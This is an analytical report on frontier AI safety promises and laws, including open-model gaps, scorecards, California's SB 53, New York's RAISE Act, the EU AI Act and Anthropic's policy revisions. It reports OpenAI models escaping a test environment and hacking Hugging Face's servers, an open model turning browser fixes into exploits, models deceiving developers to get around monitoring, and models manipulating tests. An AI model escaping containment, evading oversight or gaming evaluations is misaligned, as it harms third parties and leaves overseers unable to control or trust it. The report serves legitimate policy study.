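*Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 16, 2026 finding that open models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in hacking. The leading open model on Epoch's index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In December, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared the general ability of open and closed models using a fixed version of a popular index, and HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes his results. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated the gap from the length of tasks that models can complete.

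| Estimate (2026) | What it compares | Gap between open and closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of 4 months since January |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 175 days for Amazon's Ergo |

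These figures depend on how people measure the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the figure grew to 93 because no better open model had appeared by December 3. The gap is also larger on some tests than on others. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models* pointed out that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, did worse than Grok 4, from July 2025, on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2.

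Hardware is another obstacle. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's report lists a setup with at least 64 specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points lower than the leading open model. This keeps the strongest open models off home computers, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could still rent or buy the hardware.

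AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. But open models can already do damage while several months behind closed ones. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them.

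### What Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon have promised

Moonshot gave the clearest limit of the three when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. This is a marginal-risk limit, and apparently a loose one. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, Moonshot could publish weights almost as capable as the best of them, and the limit would rise whenever a closed developer made progress.

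AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than K3, so although the company slowed the growth of open models' hacking ability, it still added to that ability.

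The French company Mistral began offering Large 4 through its own servers on October 6, 2026, and published the weights on October 29. Before publication, it planned to give security experts and government authorities a version with fewer restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Mistral could still have withheld the weights during those three weeks, although it had already promised to publish them by the end of the month.

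Mistral acknowledged that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and said it had adjusted the safeguards accordingly. It reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among open models, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Wallace and colleagues criticized this kind of figure because it describes the model before anyone has altered it. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that after release "it’s impossible to contain access," according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He saw this partly as an advantage, because nobody can cut users off.

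Amazon was the only one of the three companies in METR's December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks, and it had conditions for halting deployment. It published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026. The license lets people modify and redistribute the model if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. If someone breaks that policy on a private server, Amazon may never find out, and if it does, its remedy would be a legal claim over the license.

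## Outsiders score the promises from public documents, 2024 to 2026

Several outside groups have graded these promises, mostly from the companies' own public documents. Their scores are easy to misread because they measure different things. The strength of a promise doesn't show whether the company keeps it, and even a strong promise that a company keeps may do little to lower the risk.

### How much the frameworks promise

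The nonprofit SaferAI published its first ratings of AI companies' risk management in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that the ratings would fill a gap while governments weren't doing such assessments themselves. SaferAI's most detailed study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), compares twelve companies' safety frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces risk, and assigns responsibility. A company scores higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may consider" it.

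Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

The standard was deliberately ambitious, so a low score doesn't by itself mean a company was careless. But a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. Other AI companies had therefore already put in writing much of what each framework lacked.

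Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but none reached 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk they would accept. The companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A reader can therefore often learn who makes the decision, but not what evidence would lead them to decide against developing or releasing a model.

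Stelling and colleagues also found promises that had become vaguer without a clear explanation. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but its September 2025 version referred only to "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In February 2025 xAI said it would have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give vetted testers unredacted versions of its publications.

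In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 document by whether they demand an action from the company's leaders or only request, encourage or allow it. They concluded that the document requests tests in three of the 24 areas of risk on a list compiled at MIT, and does not demand any tests. They also criticized the chief executive's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

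The text clearly supports the point about the chief executive, but the broader conclusion follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues argue that the framework can't demand anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that test, no voluntary policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. They also say OpenAI encourages the release of models with medium capability because it deleted that category from the framework, but the deletion only removes a requirement, which permits a release without encouraging it.

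They also wrote, mistakenly, that Sam Altman co-led the board committee that oversees these decisions, citing OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee. Altman had left it that September, about a year before their study appeared. Anyone who grades companies from published documents can make this kind of error, because old announcements stay online after the facts change.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

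The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first framework. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. None of the eight set conditions for withholding a model.

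In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and news reports. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%.

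Companies did worst on protecting model weights, whose theft can't be undone. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But a zero means only that a company had not published adequate evidence. Some of these companies largely don't develop models, and others may have had good reasons to keep their security measures secret. Meta also scored zero, but it was publishing the weights of its main models anyway.

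The highest scores are misleading in a different way. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking and similar labels for AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no image or sound models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-backed consortium, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that members shared information about risks there.

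Companies could also earn points easily on the vaguest promises. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something contradictory. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers came to doubt whether commitments this broad meant anything.

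Small differences between the scores are not meaningful. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one indicator out of 30. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on only 76% before discussing the rest. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, since roughly half of the final answers were yes.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies, so nobody recorded what they were doing before they signed.

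### Models released before their safety reports

Public documents are much better evidence when the promise is to publish a document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, describes a model's tests and safeguards. Anyone can check whether it was available on release day. In 2025 three leading companies released models without one.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability. This is a weak reason for the delay, because the public could already use the model, and labeling a release experimental doesn't make a dangerous ability safer.

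OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card and said the model didn't need a separate one because it was not a frontier model. The White House commitments partly support this answer, since they cover only models more powerful than those already available. But the answer lets OpenAI decide which of its models count as frontier models. Google could hardly have made the same argument about Gemini 2.5, which it introduced as its most intelligent model.

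The most serious case was xAI's Grok 4, which the company released on July 9 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until it released a model card in August. That month xAI also finalized its framework, dropping specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

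Stelling and colleagues still gave xAI 75% on their criterion for promising to disclose risk information to the public, level with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for the highest score. They were grading the text of the promise, though they mention Grok 4 as a case of a company failing to follow through.

### One grade for promises, conduct and results

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than the text of the promises. For the July 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and current harms. The evidence went up to June 3 and came from public sources and a survey of the companies. Five companies responded, and the institute published their answers.

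Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares these grades with the other scores, including those from AI Lab Watch (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of what companies do as well as what they promise.

| Company | White House promises kept (Wang and colleagues) | Strength of framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety practices (AI Lab Watch) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
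|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 17% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 27% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 21% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 3% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 5% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 3% | F |

The companies' rankings can be compared across columns, though their percentages can't. Meta scored slightly above Google for the strength of its framework but far below it for safety practices. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta had written more explicit commitments on modeling threats and monitoring released models, while Google more often used phrases like "if deemed necessary". Other scorecards also count areas such as safety research, where Google did better.

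The index's main finding on release limits is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The index's finding doesn't depend on its grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies.

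The grades are less reliable. The institute let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator, then averaged the results. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could run excellent tests and lose credit on both. On safety frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, partly for signing other commitments, although neither had published a framework. xAI had published one and got a D, only one step higher.

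The institute found that by June 2026 Mistral and Z.ai had still not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul. Mistral did not answer the survey. When AFP asked about its last place, the company said the index didn't suit its approach of letting users download and modify its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company that can't withdraw its models after release needs a written release policy more than one that can, though an index built around closed models may well be unfair to Mistral in some areas.

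None of these scores measures how much the promises reduced the risk. The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true. It did not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. Published test results are also limited, because readers usually can't tell how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Checking this requires access to the company's staff and records, which METR obtained for some reviews in 2026.

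Asking companies directly can fill some of the gaps. In its survey response, OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after the model had been in broad internal use for a time. No other company explained how its outside testing related to internal deployment. By disclosing this, OpenAI opened itself to criticism that the silent companies avoided.

### Whether the scores create pressure

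Supporters of scorecards can answer that even a crude grade is useful if companies dislike getting a bad one. An older index of how technology companies treat users' rights provides some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who examined the index's internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information that strengthened their position.

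The evidence is thinner for AI companies. At the time of an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index, OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy, according to *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had published one too. Anthropic may have done this because of the index, but it could also have been responding to new state laws.

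Four of the companies weakened their promises to pause despite bad publicity. In 2026, xAI did not return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Scorecards probably work best on problems that are easy to fix, such as a missing policy or a late system card. Keeping a promise to withhold a profitable model costs far more, and a company may prefer a lower grade.

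## Laws that hold companies to their own published policies, 2025 to 2026

A low score hurts a company's reputation somewhat but has few other consequences. Since January 1, 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has allowed California to sue large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks.

The law requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company may change the framework, but it must publish the new version with a reason, and it may not mislead the public about whether it is complying. If it fails in any of these duties, the state attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. With this method, lawmakers don't have to decide which safeguards a model needs, but the law requires little more than each company has chosen to promise.

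In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have prohibited certain deployments, required audits and created a regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026). One draft of SB 53 still required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the version Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 does not require them.

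### What SB 53 requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report with each release and tell the state about serious incidents. Only "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year including affiliates, need a framework. A start-up with less revenue could therefore publish the weights of an equally capable model without a framework.

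SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
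- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law's definition covers much smaller disasters than the companies' policies do, since OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It is narrower on hacking, because a cyberattack that a person closely directs with a model's help seems to fall outside it. The law also excludes the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a company can't use this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same dangerous answer. This baseline does not rise with each new model release, unlike the marginal-risk comparisons that some companies make.

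The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, how it reviews both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that rarely uses outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

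When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time of release, and it can do so in a system card. Google's three-week delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would probably break this rule today. For models used only inside the company, the developer instead sends a summary of any risk assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps it confidential.

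Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, although an early warning might help others prepare. The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

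Employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

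Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. The fine is therefore unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a model, though a public finding that a company broke its safety promises might hurt the company more.

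SB 53 requires companies to disclose their intentions and to carry them out. Stanford Law School's analysis understates the law when it concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". However, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies do what they said, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

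### New York and the European Union

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended act of March 27, 2026 contains neither provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

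Much of New York's amended act copies California's SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, but has no special protection for whistleblowers. The state's Department of Financial Services will have both rulemaking and enforcement authority (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The department can consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, a power that no agency has under SB 53.

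New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could meet this requirement even if its model were dangerous.

The European Union combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice that tells companies how they can comply. The Act's duties for general-purpose models came into force on August 2, 2025. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as the default way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter is for models that pose "systemic risk", currently those trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025); the American threshold is ten times higher.

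The safety chapter comes closest to a rule against releasing a dangerous model. Under its fourth commitment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a company sets criteria for acceptable systemic risk, determines whether its model meets them, and decides on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before going further, and may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model. But the company writes and applies the criteria itself, much as it does under the Seoul commitments.

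Even if a European company writes lenient criteria, the AI Act still requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks when it provides these models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and code of practice |
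|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 for companies' duties; August 2, 2026 for fines, under the Act as adopted in 2024 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
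| Rule against releasing a model that is too risky | Only what the company's framework contains | Removed by the 2026 amendments | In the voluntary code, using the company's own criteria |
| Can an official block a release? | No | Not on safety grounds | The Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model |

Of these three systems, only the European one gives officials power over the model itself. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and a recall would come too late for an open-weight one.

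### Two documents instead of one

California lawmakers based SB 53 on the frameworks that AI companies already had, and the companies could have used those documents to comply. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, becoming the first major AI company to say how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU code.

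Both companies explain the split by distinguishing what the law requires from what they want their own policies to do. Anthropic's scaling policy is mainly about existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, which are far above SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. Anthropic says it wants to keep that policy focused instead of expanding it to meet every legal obligation. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law.

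If every sentence in a voluntary policy could lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would remove the ambitious ones. Having a separate legal document lets the company keep experimental goals in its voluntary policy that it may not achieve. But it also lets the company keep its most important promises where the attorney general can't enforce them.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Its Frontier Governance Framework describes almost the same abilities as "Tier 3" but includes no such promise. In that document, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" without further safeguards, but it gives no measurable definition of "acceptable" and doesn't list the safeguards each tier requires. The document also omits the competitor clause,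 though OpenAI may not need one with a standard this flexible.

The legal framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" those deployed internally, where the danger is that a model might circumvent oversight. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, similarly complained that Anthropic's compliance framework was a weaker alternative to its scaling policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment, as thezvi recounts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in the autumn of 2026 that the company needed the flexibility. He also said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. If Calvin is right about the text, the attorney general would have little to enforce while only Anthropic's own staff are using a model.

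Even when a company keeps its voluntary policy separate from its framework, SB 53 forbids it from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by secretly ignoring its voluntary policy while claiming to follow it, but probably not by openly abandoning it. Nobody has tested in court whether a company can choose for itself which document counts as its framework.

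### The first complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first public accusation under SB 53 in February 2026, before OpenAI had published its separate legal framework. The group said OpenAI appeared to have deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the safeguards against a misaligned model that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for at the High level in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first that OpenAI treated as High in that category.

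OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it required those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but also that it had no definitive way to measure it and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Calvin, who had also read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

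OpenAI's interpretation may be what the framework's writers intended, but OpenAI published this clarification in the safety report for the model that needed it. A company that writes its own rules will often be the first to interpret them, and vague wording gives it more leeway. SB 53 limits that leeway in one way, because its good-faith exception covers misleading statements and the text doesn't extend it to a failure to follow the framework.

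The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the state had penalized or cleared OpenAI over the model.

The Midas Project made a second set of accusations in September, based on the new legal framework. OpenAI had written that it used risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had tested these models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company again said it was confident it had complied.

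This complaint is easier to check, because anyone can look for the tiers in the system cards. OpenAI still has a possible defense, because it wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also says it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, but doesn't say those details will include the tiers. The law may be harder to get around, because it requires a summary of every catastrophic-risk assessment the company conducted under its framework. If OpenAI assessed the danger of losing control of Astra, it should have published a summary. If it made no assessment, it has to explain how it followed a framework that lists this danger as one of four risks to assess.

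California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Neither the CBS News report nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions SB 53.

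These older laws let the state seek more than a fine, which is the only penalty a company faces for breaking its framework under SB 53. Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models without outside oversight, Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Officials can therefore try to stop a company through the courts, but they have to persuade a judge without a law written for that purpose.

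### Changing the promise before breaking it

The main weakness of SB 53 is that a company can rewrite the framework it has to follow. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release. If it skips the test, it breaks the law. But if it first changes "will" to "may", publishes the new version with a reason, and releases the model the next day without the test, it has apparently not broken the law. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change, but doesn't require the justification to be good or the new version to be as protective as the old one.

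Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4. If SB 53 had been in force and had applied to that policy, it would still have allowed the change, because Anthropic gave its reasons. The law would have helped more with Grok 4, which xAI released without the test results its framework had promised.

When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". A company can still abandon them openly, but it must publish the change within 30 days. The law is unclear about which version binds the company in the meantime. Once the change is published, critics can compare the texts and employees can object, which is a real gain over a purely voluntary policy. But the law covers only the compliance framework. Two months after publishing it, Anthropic gave up the promise to pause that had been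 central to its voluntary policy.

SB 53 may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises from the start, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a flexible one. But companies' promises were already vague before any law enforced them, so it is hard to know how much SB 53 has contributed.

Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for audits but do not require developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

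Newsom followed them on September 18 with an executive order that gave state agencies and outside experts two months to recommend stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas under consideration, including independent inspectors inside the companies, outside verification of the frameworks, an emergency shutoff for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents that would cover the Hugging Face attack. Inspectors could discover that a company was ignoring its framework, but to stop a company from weakening the framework, they would also need a standard the company had not written and the power to reject a version that fell short of it.

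## From a promise to stop to a promise to report, February to July 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its best-known promise. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risk from Anthropic's models. The company still promises to delay models in some circumstances, all of which depend on its competitors.

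Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor.

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the following months. The fourth revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8.

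### What Anthropic removed

Version 3.0 drops the rules under which Anthropic would withdraw a model, delete its weights or pause training if it could not provide adequate protection. It also drops the plan for a fourth safety level, ASL-4, whose security standard was meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Anthropic now only recommends such security to the industry as a whole.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. Williams and Freund explain that the main difference is for future models, where Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if its competitors had weaker ones, and now starts from weaker safeguards. It will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

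The new policy also drops radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of dangers, along with hacking, which the old policy had listed as an ability under study, without a threshold. Anthropic gave no reason for either removal. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may no longer expect these risks to lead to a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers.

Version 3.0 also dropped a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching, and set a much higher one. The old threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. The timing looks bad, but the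 old threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

### Plans for one company, recommendations for all

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table summarizes both for the four thresholds in version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
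|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument, covering well-resourced groups |
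| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and behavior, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe |
| Automating AI research | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering the most powerful states, the company's own insiders and the models themselves |

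At the last threshold, the recommendations would probably require a developer to have controls that stop even its own chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It doesn't promise to follow the recommendations on its own, because one developer can't ensure safety across the industry.

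Anthropic mentions irreversible harm only in the third row. That row's threshold covers AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe." Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommendation for this threshold but doesn't guarantee it, because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. Its firm commitment is to describe the situation, and it no longer promises unconditionally to stop.

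### How the thresholds moved between February and July

The threshold for automated AI research matters most, because it also determines which models Anthropic calls "highly capable". In version 3.0, a model reached it if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. In April, Anthropic said it meant the rate of improvement, which is harder to double because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

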